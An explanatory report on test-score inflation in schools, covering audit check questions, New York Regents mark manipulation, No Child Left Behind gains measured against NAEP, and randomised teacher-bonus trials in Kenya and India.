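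If the check questions are introduced only in the third year, nobody knows *A₁*, but researchers can still compare groups of pupils. If the gap between ordinary and check questions is 24 points in schools under heavy pressure and 16 points in other schools, the extra 8 points suggest more inflation in the first group. This method can't measure total inflation, because if scores in both groups were inflated by the same amount, the comparison would show no difference.

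Koretz and Béguin set out five designs, which differ mainly in when the check questions enter the test.

| When check questions enter | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| In the first year, with the same ones kept | Both kinds of question share one scale | Designers must guess what teachers will exploit, and teachers may learn the check questions |
| In the first year, in sets that rotate | Teachers find them harder to learn | Designers must still guess |
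| After two or more years | Designers can aim at patterns that teachers are known to use | Statewide inflation up to then stays hidden |
| Some in the first year and more later | The early ones can link the later ones to the original scale | They take up more of the test, and the early ones must still be free of inflation |
| Later, with pupils elsewhere taking both kinds | A shared scale is possible despite the late start | It is expensive, and the other pupils may differ in curriculum or effort |

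Inflation from the early years stays hidden in the third design because of how states compare one year's test with the next. They repeat some questions, called linking questions. If pupils do better on these, the statistical model raises its estimate of how much pupils know. If test preparation has made the linking questions easier, the model counts inflation as learning and moves the whole scale up by an unknown amount. Any check questions added afterwards are then rated as harder than they really are, which hides part of the true gap.

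The difference in pupils' performance on the two kinds of question measures inflation only if the check questions belong to the domain, teachers have not prepared pupils for them, and pupils try about equally hard on both kinds. The same conditions apply to a separate audit test. Designers of check questions also need a sound estimate of how hard those questions would have been without any test preparation.

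Most failures of these conditions hide inflation. Designers who overlook a trick will not write a question that detects it, and teachers who learn to recognise the check questions can drill those too. In the design that uses pupils from elsewhere, low effort by those pupils can also hide inflation. Koretz and Béguin knew of a high-school trial in which most pupils left the difficult written questions blank. If pupils in the comparison group do that, the check questions will look harder than they are, and the designers will allow too much for their difficulty. Check questions on material outside the domain would cause the opposite error, making sound scores look inflated.

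Briggs (2010) rejected the approach in a published reply, *Validate High Stakes Inferences by Designing Good Experiments, Not Audit Items*. Randomly assigning schools to more or less pressure could show what the pressure caused, which check questions cannot do. But such an experiment is hard to run once a whole state is under the same policy, while check questions can be part of every year's test.

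### Three trials in New York

Koretz and colleagues tried the method on New York's mathematics tests in three grades. They already knew from NAEP that the state's scores were inflated, so they tested only whether check questions could detect the inflation.

To write the check questions, Koretz and colleagues compared New York's standards with the NAEP framework and, in a grade that NAEP does not test, with the Massachusetts standards. New York's were substantially narrower than either. They also sorted the old test questions by standard and checked each year's for omissions and repetitions. Some check questions covered material missing from New York's standards. A teacher can reasonably object to a test of material the state never required, so the researchers expected these questions to be controversial and identified which results included them.

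| Trial | Where the check questions appeared | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Six in each form of a separate field test, which the state used to try out new questions | The researchers chose the questions | Small samples, and pupils had little reason to try |
| B | Up to four in each form of the real test | Large samples, and the test counted | Very few check questions per pupil |
| C | Questions in the longer 2011 test on standards the state had not tested before | Large samples and more check questions per pupil | The researchers did not choose the questions, which were all of one type |

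The third trial was unplanned. When the state broadened its tests in 2011, the questions on newly included standards could serve as content check questions. They were suited to detecting neglect of previously untested material, but not coaching on the style of familiar questions.

None of the trials had a reliable baseline from before the inflation began, so the researchers compared groups of pupils. Earlier studies had found more test preparation in schools with many poor pupils and for "bubble" pupils, who had scored just below the proficiency mark the year before. If the check questions worked, pupils in both groups should have had a wider gap between their scores on ordinary and check questions than other pupils did.

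In many of the trials, the gap between scores on predictable and unfamiliar questions was wider in poor schools and among "bubble pupils", those just below the pass mark. The result for bubble pupils is more convincing. Poor schools might struggle with unfamiliar questions for reasons unrelated to test preparation, such as less experienced teachers. It is harder to find another reason why bubble pupils should do unusually well on predictable questions in particular. Koretz and colleagues considered this comparison the most important because it follows directly from the teachers' incentives.

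In other trials, the gap was no wider for the groups expected to have more inflation. Scores in New York were certainly inflated, so the method, in the form tested, failed in these trials. Many of the failures could be due to low statistical power. Each pupil answered four check questions, so one badly chosen question could spoil a quarter of the evidence. Before the 2011 changes, many pupils also scored close to the maximum on the ordinary test, which left little room for differences between groups to appear. Comparing groups also biases the results towards finding nothing, because inflation that all pupils share cancels out. Koretz and colleagues called the overall bias severe and conservative, meaning that it worked against detecting inflation.

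The trials support using check questions as a warning sign, but they don't show how inflated New York's scores were. A school system that found no gap could not safely conclude that its scores were sound. In a 2020 blog post for the National Council on Measurement in Education, an association of testing specialists, Koretz wrote that researchers had still learned very little about which predictable patterns offer the most opportunity for inflation, and that there had been only a few serious attempts to redesign tests with the problem in mind.

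### A pile-up of marks at the pass line

New York's high-school exams had a different problem, which arose in the marking. The state has run these exams, the Regents Examinations, since 1878. From 2004 to 2010, pupils had to pass them in five core subjects to graduate. A score of 65 out of 100 in each counted towards a Regents diploma, and earlier cohorts could earn a lesser "local" diploma with 55. Teachers marked their own school's papers, including essays and other written answers.

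Wall Street Journal reporters obtained nearly a decade of scores under the state's freedom of information law and asked economists to look for anomalies (Andrews, 2016, *Test-score inflation can boost graduation rates but comes with consequences*). Pupils were five times as likely to score 65 as 64 in English, and 14 times as likely in history.

In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019) used about 1.6 million exams taken by more than 500,000 New York City pupils to work out how many marks teachers had altered. Among so many pupils, the number at each score should change smoothly from one score to the next. Thousands of pupils wouldn't naturally know enough for a 65 while hardly any knew just enough for a 64. A dip just below the pass line with a spike on it therefore suggests that somebody raised marks that had fallen just short.

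The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the scores away from the pass lines and used it to predict how many pupils should have scored near them. They then counted the papers missing below each line and the extra papers at or just above it. If teachers had moved papers across, the two numbers should be about equal, and they were. They averaged the two to reduce the effect of chance. Suppose the curve predicts 1,000 papers with scores from 60 to 64 and 200 with exactly 65, but schools report 600 of each. Then 400 papers are missing below the line and 400 extra papers are on it, so teachers have lifted 40 per cent of the near misses.

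The real figure was slightly higher. Teachers lifted more than 40 per cent of the scores that would have fallen just short. These made up about 6 per cent of all core exams. One more point on an English or social studies essay typically raised the final score by about four, so a pupil on 63 would move to 67. This is why the spike was not always at exactly 65.

Pupils could not have produced the spike by aiming for the pass mark, because only the markers had the chart that converted points into final scores. In an earlier working-paper version of the study, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2016) also checked the city's tests for grades 3 to 8. Those tests had important cut scores too, but the state marked them centrally, and the distribution of their scores was smooth around those cut scores.

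Honest re-marking might explain part of the pile-up. The state required schools to mark mathematics and science papers a second time if they scored from 60 to 64, just below the pass mark. This rule could raise marks that were too harsh, but it did not correct lenient marks that had let pupils just pass. Re-marking is unlikely to be the main explanation, however, because the pile-up was larger in English and social studies, where the rule did not apply.

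The state's reforms provided the clearest evidence. In 2011 the Board of Regents ordered schools to stop re-marking papers just below the pass lines, and the manipulation fell by about 80 per cent. In 2012 the Board had teachers from other schools mark the papers at central sites, and the manipulation disappeared.

### Why teachers lifted marks, and what happened to the pupils

Pressure on schools does not seem to have been the main cause of the manipulation, which was almost as common before No Child Left Behind and New York City's own school grades as afterwards. In a randomised experiment, paying teachers for better results, mostly Regents pass rates, had no effect on it. Dee and colleagues concluded that many teachers wanted to spare pupils the consequences of failing, so the high stakes for pupils were apparently enough to cause manipulation.

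Every school raised some marks, but the share of near misses they raised ranged from 24 per cent at a school near the bottom of the range to almost 60 per cent at one near the top. The share depended partly on which teachers marked the exam. Black and Hispanic pupils had their marks raised more often overall because more of them scored close to a pass line. The working paper found that, among pupils that close, they were less likely than others to have their marks raised, but this difference had largely disappeared in the published version.

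Raising marks would have affected pass rates much more than average scores. If teachers raised 6 per cent of papers by five points each, the average would rise by only 0.3 points out of 100. But nearly all of the increases happen at a pass line, where they determine who graduates.

Dee and colleagues estimated the effect on pupils by comparing how outcomes changed after the reforms for pupils who scored near a pass line and for other pupils. Having a mark lifted raised a pupil's chance of graduating from high school by 16.7 percentage points, an increase of about a fifth. It also lowered the chance of taking the courses and exams for an advanced diploma by 9.8 points, or about a quarter. These published estimates are smaller than those in the 2016 version, which found an increase of 21.9 points and a reduction of 11.0 points.

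Failing an exam could have two consequences that would explain both effects. A pupil who fails has to retake the exam, and often the course, and may get discouraged and drop out. A pupil who stays may learn the introductory algebra properly the second time and be ready for the next course. Lifting the mark removes this risk of dropping out, but also the second chance to learn. The estimates cannot show whether widespread lifting also changed how schools taught pupils near the line, or how much employers trusted the diploma.

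Studies elsewhere have found that inflated marks can both help and harm pupils. In Sweden, pupils whose teachers had inflated their marks completed between half a year and a year more education. When Romania installed cameras to stop cheating in its school-leaving exam, fewer poor pupils got into college. But an American study found that pupils from middle schools where cheating had taken place were more likely to drop out of high school later.

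## No Child Left Behind: how much of the gain was real

Most of the evidence so far comes from single states and cities that had chosen their own tests and penalties. The No Child Left Behind Act, which President George W. Bush signed in January 2002, put public schools in every state under similar pressure. It also required states to take part in NAEP every two years to receive federal money. Researchers could therefore compare gains on state tests with gains on NAEP across much of the country and ask whether the pressure had led pupils to learn more.

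### What the law required

States had to test pupils in reading and mathematics every year from grade 3 to grade 8, and at least once in high school. Each state wrote its own standards and tests, chose its own cut score for "proficient", and set targets that rose from its 2002 results to 100 per cent proficiency in 2014. A school made "adequate yearly progress" only if it met the target overall and for each large enough group of pupils, such as black pupils or pupils with disabilities. States had to apply such rules to all public schools to qualify for grants under Title I, the main federal programme for disadvantaged pupils (Riddle, 2007, *Adequate Yearly Progress (AYP)*). Schools that kept falling short had to let pupils transfer, then pay for tutoring, and could finally face closure or a state takeover.

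The rules were looser than they sound. Ho and Polikoff describe a provision called Safe Harbor, under which a school also met its target if the share of pupils below proficient fell by a tenth. A school with 50 proficient pupils out of 100 and a target of 75 per cent therefore needed only five more proficient pupils. In California, which also made a generous allowance for statistical error, it needed only two more. States also set the minimum size for a group of pupils to count, which ranged from 5 to 100. Under Kentucky's choices on such matters, 75 per cent fewer schools failed than under stricter rules.

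### Why the percentages could not settle it

In *Gauging Growth*, Fuller, Wright and colleagues (2007) compared state results with NAEP results from 1992 to 2006, concentrating on fourth-graders. They found that the growth in scores had largely faded after 2002. Mathematics scores kept rising, but more slowly. Many states kept reporting progress, and Fuller and colleagues found that the gap between state and federal results had grown since 2001.

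A slowdown on NAEP does not prove that the law failed, since scores might have slowed even more without it. The percentages are hard to compare as well. How far they move depends on how many pupils start near the cut score, and most states set the bar for proficiency much lower than NAEP did. Suppose scores follow a bell-shaped curve and every pupil improves by 0.1 SD:

| Cut score | Above it before | Above it after | Change, percentage points |
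|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 SD below the original average | 93.3% | 94.5% | +1.2 |
| At the original average | 50.0% | 54.0% | +4.0 |
| 1 SD above the original average | 15.9% | 18.4% | +2.5 |

The same progress by pupils would raise the pass rate by 4 points on a state test with its cut score at the average, but by 2.5 points on a test with a cut score 1 SD higher. That gap could be mistaken for score inflation. If the state's cut score were very low, the same progress would raise its pass rate by less than the other test's, which could hide real inflation.

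In real results, the choice of cut score can even change the direction of a trend. *Discrepancies Between Score Trends from NAEP and State Tests* (Ho, 2007) shows that between 2003 and 2005, the change in the share of Arizona fourth graders reaching the cut score in NAEP reading ranged from a rise of one percentage point to a fall of two, depending on which of NAEP's three cut scores was used.

### State trends and NAEP trends

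To avoid this problem, Ho asked how likely it was that a randomly chosen pupil from 2005 would outscore a randomly chosen pupil from 2003 on the same test. If nothing has changed, the probability is 50 per cent. It does not depend on a cut score, or on how the publisher spaces out the points on the scale, because it uses only the order of the scores. Ho then converted the probability, *P*, into a distance in standard deviations:

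*V* = √2 × Φ⁻¹(*P*)

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell-shaped curve. *V* is how far apart two such curves, each with an SD of one, must be to produce the probability *P*.

States did not publish every pupil's score, so Ho estimated *P* from the percentages of pupils who reached each cut score, and left out tests with fewer than three cut scores. Ho also left out comparisons where the state had changed its test or cut scores, or had not tested the right grade in both years. That left 82 of the 200 possible comparisons across 50 states, two subjects and two grades.

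On average, scores rose by 0.115 SD on the state tests and 0.031 SD on NAEP. With gains of this size, a randomly chosen pupil from the later year has a 53.2 per cent chance of outscoring one from the earlier year on a state test, and a 50.9 per cent chance on NAEP. The state trend was more positive in 62 of the 82 comparisons. In 21 comparisons, state scores rose while NAEP scores fell, and the reverse happened in four. Random error in pupils' scores makes gains look smaller in SD units. Ho could correct for this on NAEP but not on the state tests, so the true gap between state and NAEP gains was probably somewhat wider.

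Fourth-grade mathematics was the only combination of grade and subject in which the average state and NAEP trends did not differ significantly, and the only one in which NAEP scores clearly rose.

The gap has since narrowed but has not disappeared. reardon and colleagues put it at about 0.05 SD per two-year period between 2009 and 2024, leaving out the pandemic years from 2019 to 2022. Their results for the later part of that period again show the smallest gap in fourth-grade mathematics:

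| Average change per two years, 2015–19 and 2022–24 | State tests, SD | NAEP, SD | Gap, SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth-grade mathematics | +0.044 | +0.018 | 0.026 |
| Eighth-grade mathematics | +0.028 | −0.013 | 0.041 |
| Fourth-grade reading | +0.025 | −0.036 | 0.062 |
| Eighth-grade reading | +0.019 | −0.041 | 0.060 |

In the other three rows, pupils improved on the state tests and got worse on NAEP. A difference of 0.05 SD over two years is small, but it would reach 0.25 SD if it continued for a decade on the same test. By then the law had changed as well. The federal government began to exempt states from parts of it in 2011, and the Every Student Succeeds Act, which replaced the law in 2015, applied sanctions to far fewer schools.

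### Evidence of real learning

Scores rose more on state tests than on NAEP, which shows that the state gains overstated progress on what NAEP measures. We can't tell from this gap what would have happened without the law, because the law covered every state at once and left no unaffected group for comparison.

Dee and Jacob (2009), in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement*, compared the many states that had already attached consequences to schools' scores before 2002 with the states that never had. The law changed less for the first group, so if it affected learning, its effects should have been larger in the second.

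The method compares each group of states with its own earlier trend on NAEP. Suppose that by 2007, states new to accountability scored 10 points above their old trend, and states with earlier systems scored 3 points above theirs. Something other than the new law, such as a change in the economy, may have raised scores everywhere by 3 points, so the law's estimated effect is the remaining 7. Dee and Jacob refined this by counting the years each state had gone without accountability since 1991–92, which was 4 for Texas and 11 for states that had none before the law.

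Dee and Jacob estimated that No Child Left Behind had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores on NAEP by 0.22 SD by 2007. Their later article, *Evaluating NCLB* (2010), put the figure at 0.23 SD, or 7.2 points on NAEP's scale. This estimate compares states with no earlier accountability system with states that had introduced one in 1997. Pupils typically gain about 12 points a year between fourth and eighth grade, so the effect was worth more than half a year of learning. The eighth-grade effect in mathematics was 0.10 SD, just short of statistical significance, and there was no effect on reading in either grade.

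Schools did not have to pass NAEP, so drilling for a state test is unlikely to explain the gain. Low achievers also benefited. In fourth-grade mathematics, the law raised scores by 0.29 SD at the 10th percentile and 0.17 SD at the 90th. In Chicago, by contrast, Neal and Schanzenbach found that the lowest achievers gained nothing, though their study covered a single city and used the high-stakes tests themselves.

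The estimate depends on the assumption that, without the law, the two groups of states would have departed from their earlier trends by the same amount. Nobody can test this directly, but Dee and Jacob checked it indirectly by applying their method to poverty rates and household incomes, which the law should not have changed. They found no effect on either.

Dee and Jacob's choice of starting date matters more. They counted 2002–03 as the first year of the law, but many states did not have their new systems fully in place until a year later. When they used 2003–04 instead, the fourth-grade effect fell from 0.22 SD to 0.09 SD, though it was still statistically significant. The earlier date is reasonable because schools knew by then what was coming, and Dee and Jacob found that starting even earlier made little difference. Even so, the 0.22 SD estimate is less certain than it appears when quoted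 alone.

In 2006, Lee had made a similar comparison of states with strong and weak accountability but found no effect on achievement. Dee and Jacob replied that the study had NAEP results only up to 2005 and had missed several states with earlier accountability systems. Lee's analysis did produce a positive estimate for fourth-grade mathematics. When Lee controlled for other differences between states, the estimate grew by about a fifth but became less precise, so it was no longer statistically significant.

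Wong and colleagues (2015), whose study Ho and Polikoff summarise, later used a similar method and found an effect of about the same size on elementary mathematics. They also found a significant improvement in middle-school mathematics and weak evidence of one in elementary reading. The effects were stronger in states with a higher bar for proficiency, which is plausible because a lower bar would have put less pressure on schools.

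Little of the gain can have come from the help the law offered to pupils in failing schools. Few took up the tutoring, and very few changed schools, often because there was nowhere else to go. The gains more likely came from schools responding to the publicity and the threat of sanctions. Before 2002, Hanushek and Raymond had found that NAEP scores grew faster in states that attached consequences to schools' results, but they could find no clear effect in states that only published them.

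The two kinds of evidence agree fairly well. In fourth-grade mathematics, Ho found that state and NAEP scores rose together, and Dee and Jacob found a substantial effect of the law. In reading, state scores rose but NAEP scores barely moved, and Dee and Jacob found none. The reported gains in early mathematics were therefore largely real, at least in the law's first years, while those in reading were mostly not matched by progress on NAEP.

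### Small effects or large ones

In 2011 the National Research Council, which advises the US government, reviewed programmes that attach rewards or penalties to test scores. The council concluded, as Ho and Polikoff quote it, that the overall effects on suitable low-stakes tests tended to be small and were "effectively zero for a number of programs". The programmes had not raised achievement enough to bring the United States close to the highest-achieving countries.

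Ho and Polikoff themselves conclude that school accountability often raises average achievement, especially in mathematics and in the early grades. They suggest two reasons for the difference. First, many of the positive results appeared after 2011, in studies with better methods. Second, whether an effect is "small" depends on the comparison. An effect of 0.2 SD would leave American pupils well behind those in the leading countries, but Ho and Polikoff argue that it is large for an education policy, particularly if it builds up over several grades.

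The results of newer studies vary more than this suggests. Several compared schools just above and just below the line for a poor rating, since such schools are otherwise much alike. Researchers found positive effects in North Carolina, Wisconsin and Kentucky, essentially none in Louisiana and Michigan, and effects ranging from zero to negative in New York State.

Ho and Polikoff's favourable verdict is also limited to policies that judge schools. They find that exams pupils must pass to graduate have no effect on achievement and slightly reduce graduation rates. They also think accountability has done little to close the gaps between groups of pupils, although this was one of the law's main purposes. In North Carolina, for example, it narrowed the gap between black and white pupils by 4 to 10 per cent.

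So the two reviews disagree mainly about what to compare the evidence with. A gain of 0.2 SD in one subject would disappoint a government that hoped to catch up with the world's best school systems, but it might please one choosing between ordinary school reforms, if the side effects were tolerable.

### Koretz and Goldhaber

In *The Testing Charade*, Koretz accepts that test-based accountability improved younger pupils' mathematics, but argues that the damage greatly outweighs this gain. He points to widespread bad test preparation, large score inflation, cheating, and new teachers who learn that drilling for a test is good teaching. He says the last of these harms has the least evidence behind it.

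The economist Dan Goldhaber found Koretz's book slanted in his review for Education Next, *A Gloomy Perspective on High-Stakes Testing*. Koretz had called cheating a "widespread scourge" while admitting that nobody knew how common it was. Goldhaber's main counter-example was Washington, D.C., which judged its teachers partly by test scores, with some of the highest stakes in the country. Its pupils made impressive gains on NAEP as well as on the district's own tests. Goldhaber argued that Koretz should take those gains seriously, since he treats NAEP as the best available audit test. Goldhaber also doubted whether the alternatives Koretz admired abroad, such as Finland's reliance on professional judgement, would work in American schools.

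Koretz replied in *A Realistic Perspective on High-Stakes Testing* that he had never called the policy "an unmitigated disaster", and that Goldhaber had not answered the evidence on inflation or test preparation. He wrote that success in one district does not change the national average, because if some districts did better than average, others must have done worse. He agreed that there was much less evidence about what should replace the policy.

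Koretz also gave three reasons to discount the gains in mathematics. The gains do not seem to last until the end of high school, as Goldhaber had acknowledged. They are much smaller on two other tests, the long-term version of NAEP and TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science. And many teachers took time from other subjects to teach more mathematics, so pupils may have learned more mathematics but less in those subjects.

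The first reason is serious for anyone who cares what school-leavers know. The second casts more doubt on the size of the national improvement than on Dee and Jacob's estimate, because they compared states that all took the same version of NAEP. Anything about that version that raised scores equally everywhere would not affect their comparison. On the third, Dee and Jacob found no significant effect on science scores and could rule out effects larger than about 0.10 SD. But they had only one round of science results from after the law, and they did not test whether pupils had learned less history, art or music.

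Goldhaber and Koretz both rely on Dee and Jacob for evidence of the law's benefits. They disagree about whether the harm is an unavoidable result of judging schools by tests or could be reduced by better tests and a wider set of measures. The studies of No Child Left Behind can't settle this, because they estimate the effects of the law as states carried it out.

### How far NAEP can be trusted as an audit

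All of these judgements depend on NAEP. Ho warned against assuming that NAEP is correct and that any state test with different results is wrong. He compared the two tests to two children who are not twins, so there is no reason to expect them to be the same height.

Some differences in content are obvious. Several states, including California and Massachusetts, tested English language arts, which covers more than NAEP's reading test. Pupils could have improved at writing or grammar without becoming better readers. To see how much such differences matter, Ho and colleagues sorted the questions on state tests into NAEP's categories. In two studies, they found that differences in content could not fully account for the gaps in scores. They found the sorting difficult because the states had not written their questions to fit those categories.

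Pupils' effort could also produce a gap, if they tried harder each year on the state test but not on NAEP. Nobody has measured this across the states. The added effort would have to affect reading more than fourth-grade mathematics to explain the pattern in the results, and there is no obvious reason it should.

NAEP is also imprecise for a single state, because it typically tests about 1,750 pupils in 100 schools per state for each subject and grade. According to Reardon and colleagues, the typical error in a state's two-year NAEP change is about 0.047 SD, almost exactly the average gap between state tests and NAEP. A gap of that size in one state over two years therefore means very little. The average across hundreds of comparisons is much more reliable, since errors in opposite directions largely cancel out.

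State trends contain errors, mostly from matching one year's test to the next. State tests and NAEP also measure partly different things, so a large state gain is a poor predictor of a gain on NAEP. Estimates by Reardon and colleagues for 2015 to 2024 imply that a state reporting a gain of 0.13 SD, well above average, should expect a change on NAEP of only about 0.01 SD. The other 0.12 SD is not necessarily inflation, because roughly 40 to 50 per cent of the variation in state trends is probably error, and some of the rest may be real progress on material that NAEP does not cover.

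### States that move the cut score

New York's proficiency rates fell in 2010 because the state raised its cut scores. Lowering cut scores raises proficiency rates. Between 2022 and 2024, the scale or cut scores changed for nearly a quarter of the state tests that reardon and colleagues examined. The share was more than 80 per cent from 2013 to 2015, when many states adopted new tests linked to the Common Core, a set of shared academic standards. The researchers left these cases out, so their gap of 0.05 SD does not include the effect of easier cut scores.

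Wisconsin and Oklahoma changed their cut scores in 2024. In both states, the share of pupils counted as proficient in reading rose, while NAEP reading scores did not improve between 2022 and 2024. As in New York, the rise reflects a change of label, not score inflation, but a parent comparing the new percentage with the old one could easily mistake it for progress.

### Mississippi and the pupils held back

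In Mississippi, people dispute the NAEP gain itself. The state's fourth-grade reading score rose by about ten points between 2013 and 2019, one of the largest improvements in the country. Since 2015, a state law has required third-graders to pass a reading test to enter fourth grade, with some exemptions. The law also paid for teacher training and reading coaches. Supporters credit the improvement to better teaching. Sceptics reply that holding back the weakest readers keeps them out of the fourth-grade sample, and that eighth-grade scores have improved much less.

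Some arithmetic helps to separate the two explanations. Suppose a state begins to hold back 8 per cent of its third-graders, who would have scored 50 points below their classmates in fourth grade. In the first year, these students are missing from fourth grade, so its average rises by 4 points although nobody has learned more. In the second year, they enter fourth grade while the next group is held back. The only lasting difference is their extra year of school. If that year is worth 12 points, the figure Dee and Jacob give for a year's progress in mathematics, the average is about 1 point higher than it would have been without the policy.

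On these assumptions, removing weak readers from the sample cannot by itself explain a ten-point rise that lasts for years. Holding pupils back could explain more of the rise if the state held back many more of them, or if they learned much more in the repeated year than in an ordinary one. The fourth-graders would then really be reading better, but some of them would be a year older than the pupils they were outscoring in other states.

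The research on such policies elsewhere supports part of each side's case. Ho and Polikoff report that pupils who repeat a grade often score substantially higher afterwards, but the size of the benefit depends on whether researchers compare them with pupils in the same grade or of the same age. The benefit may also shrink over time. Effects on finishing high school are close to zero or slightly negative, and holding pupils back in later grades seems to do the most harm. These studies estimate the effect on the children who were held back, so they cannot show how much of Mississippi's improvement came from the training and coaching that reached everyone else.

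## Kenya and India: randomised trials of bonus pay for teachers

Dee and Jacob could not directly test the main assumption behind their estimate for No Child Left Behind. A randomised trial avoids this problem. If researchers choose at random which schools can earn a bonus, the two groups of schools differ at the start only by chance, and a later gap too large to be chance must come from the bonus. Researchers ran such trials in Kenya and in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. In both, they also gave pupils questions that teachers had less reason to prepare for, and the results differed between the two trials.

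### One reward for two tasks

Economic theory allows for either result. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, set out the standard model and used teachers as an example. Supporters of paying teachers for test scores expected them to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill basic skills.

In the model, teachers divide their effort between a task that the employer can measure, such as teaching basic skills, and one that it cannot, such as teaching pupils to think. Without a bonus they do some of both, because they find the work satisfying up to a point. A bonus for the measured task gives them a reason to spend more hours on it. The effect on the other task depends on whether those extra hours make it harder, by tiring the teachers, or easier, since marking arithmetic homework, for example, may show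 them where the class's reasoning goes wrong.

Suppose that each extra hour of measured work either displaces half an hour of the other kind or encourages an extra half-hour of it:

| Weekly hours | Measured task | Unmeasured task |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 10 | 10 |
| Bonus, tasks compete | 14 | 8 |
| Bonus, tasks support each other | 14 | 12 |

As in the earlier example of five topics, the score alone cannot show which of the last two rows has happened.

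Holmstrom and Milgrom also worked out how large the bonus should be. Leaving aside errors in measurement, their formula amounts to:

best bonus = *v₁* − *k* × *v₂*

Here *v₁* and *v₂* are the values of one more hour of measured and unmeasured work, and *k* is the number of unmeasured hours that each extra measured hour displaces. In the second row of the table, *k* is ½. If an unmeasured hour is worth twice as much as a measured one, the four measured hours gained are worth the same as the two unmeasured hours lost, and the best bonus is zero. In the third row, *k* is −½, and with the same relative values the best bonus is twice the value of a measured hour. Random errors in the scores reduce the best bonus, because teachers dislike pay that depends on luck.

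In the extreme case, an hour of work is equally tiring whichever task the teacher spends it on, so even a small bonus draws all the teacher's effort to the measured task. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that if the unmeasured task is essential, a fixed wage is best in this case, even when the employer can measure the other task perfectly. Another remedy is to give the two tasks to different teachers.

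Chicago's teachers seem to have shifted effort towards the tested subjects, which suggests that the tasks competed for their effort there. But *k* may differ between school systems, and theory alone cannot determine it.

### Kenya: prizes for exam results

*Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) studied 100 primary schools in western Kenya that the education ministry had identified as especially in need of help. In 1998 a Dutch charity, International Child Support, offered 50 of them, chosen at random, a two-year prize scheme for teachers of grades 4 to 8.

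The prizes ranged from bed linen and a blanket, worth about $26, to a suit worth about $51, or 21 to 43 per cent of a typical month's salary. All the eligible teachers in a winning school received the same prize. Half of the prizes went to schools with high average scores on the government's district exams and half to schools that had improved. Of the 50 schools, 24 won a prize.

To discourage schools from keeping weak pupils away from the exams, the charity counted every pupil enrolled at the start towards the school's average. A pupil who missed the exams received 0 in English and 15 in each of the other six subjects, where guessing would probably have earned 25.

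| Prize schools compared with the others | First year | Second year | Year after the prizes ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the prize formula, SD | +0.13 | +0.22 | About 0 |
| Pupils taking the government exams, percentage points | +6.4 | +7.0 | −0.5 |
| Score on the government exams, SD | +0.05 | +0.14 | +0.08 |
| Score on a separate exam without prizes, SD | +0.05 | −0.02 | Too few schools |

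About two thirds of the second-year gain on the prize formula came from persuading more pupils to sit the exams. A pupil who missed the exams was counted as scoring about 13 marks on average across the seven subjects, while a typical pupil who sat them scored 38. Getting another 7 per cent of pupils to sit the exams therefore raised a school's average by almost 1.8 marks, or 0.14 SD, without anyone learning more. The dropout rate did not change, so the additional candidates were already enrolled.

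The other third came from higher exam scores. To find out whether these reflected wider learning, the charity gave its own exams in all 100 schools, with no consequences attached to the results. In the first year, these exams were multiple-choice, like almost all the government ones, and the gains on both were small. In the second year, most of the charity's questions asked pupils to fill in a blank. By then, pupils in the prize schools were doing better than other pupils on the government exams but not on the charity's.

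Some of the improvement seems to have come from answering technique. Teachers in the preparation sessions told pupils not to leave multiple-choice questions blank. On the harder part of the charity's English exam, the prize schools' advantage was 3.6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 2.2 points on fill-in questions, and only the first was statistically significant. That part had only four multiple-choice questions, so this is weak evidence by itself.

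The changes in teachers' behaviour fit the same explanation. Teachers were absent about 20 per cent of the time, and the prizes did not change this, their homework or their classroom methods. Before the scheme, about 40 per cent of headmasters reported extra preparation sessions. By the second year, headmasters in the prize schools were 7.4 percentage points more likely to report them. Of the teachers, 75 per cent said they had set more homework because of the prizes, but their pupils' reports showed no increase.

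Glewwe and colleagues concluded that the scheme had produced narrow gains with little sign of broader learning, but acknowledged that their estimates were imprecise. The difference between the effects on the two exams was not statistically significant, and a real gain of about 0.1 SD on the charity's exam falls within the margin of error. After the prizes ended, the remaining advantage on the government exams was too uncertain to show whether pupils had kept all of their gains or none.

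### Andhra Pradesh: a bonus for every point

The Indian trial was larger, and its designers tried to avoid several known problems with bonus pay. *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) reports results from 300 government primary schools chosen to represent rural Andhra Pradesh. In 100 schools, each teacher could earn a bonus for the progress of their own pupils. In another 100, teachers could earn equal shares of a bonus for the school's progress. The remaining 100 had no bonus.

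In the first year, which began in 2005, the formula was:

bonus in rupees = 500 × (gain in average score, in percentage points, − 5)

A teacher whose class improved by 12 points therefore earned a bonus of 3,500 rupees, compared with a monthly salary of about 8,000. A gain of 5 points or less earned nothing. The first test came just after the summer holidays, when pupils had probably forgotten some material. The researchers set this threshold to avoid paying teachers when pupils merely relearned it, and dropped the threshold in the second year.

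Teachers had no reason to concentrate on pupils near a pass mark, since every pupil's progress counted towards the average. In the first year, a child who missed the final test counted as having made no progress, and in the second year as having lost five points. No child's loss could count for more than five points, so a teacher could not gain by keeping a weak pupil at home. Pupils in the bonus schools were no more likely to miss the tests.

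| After two years | Earned a bonus | Effect, SD |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Yes | +0.27 |
| Language (Telugu) | Yes | +0.17 |
| Science | No | +0.11 |
| Social studies | No | +0.18 |

The researchers checked whether teachers had just drilled old questions. In the second year, pupils in the bonus schools scored 4.3 percentage points higher than other pupils on questions that had appeared in an earlier test and 3.9 points higher on new ones. Their advantage was also about as large on multiple-choice questions as on other questions, except in language in the second year, where it was larger on multiple-choice questions.

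About 70 per cent of the questions were routine, resembling the textbook exercises. The rest tested the same knowledge in an unfamiliar way, much like the style check questions in New York. Pupils in the bonus schools did better on both kinds, with no significant difference between the two gains. This is good evidence against simple coaching, but weaker than evidence from a separate audit test, because the unfamiliar questions also counted towards the bonus and teachers had seen a year's worth of them before the second round.

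The gains in science and social studies are harder to attribute to the bonus tests, since schools knew that these subjects would not count. Muralidharan and Sundararaman found that the gains largely disappeared once they controlled for each pupil's progress in mathematics and language. Children who could read better apparently learned more science and social studies. Teaching mathematics and language helped with the other subjects through what pupils learned, rather than by making teaching less tiring.

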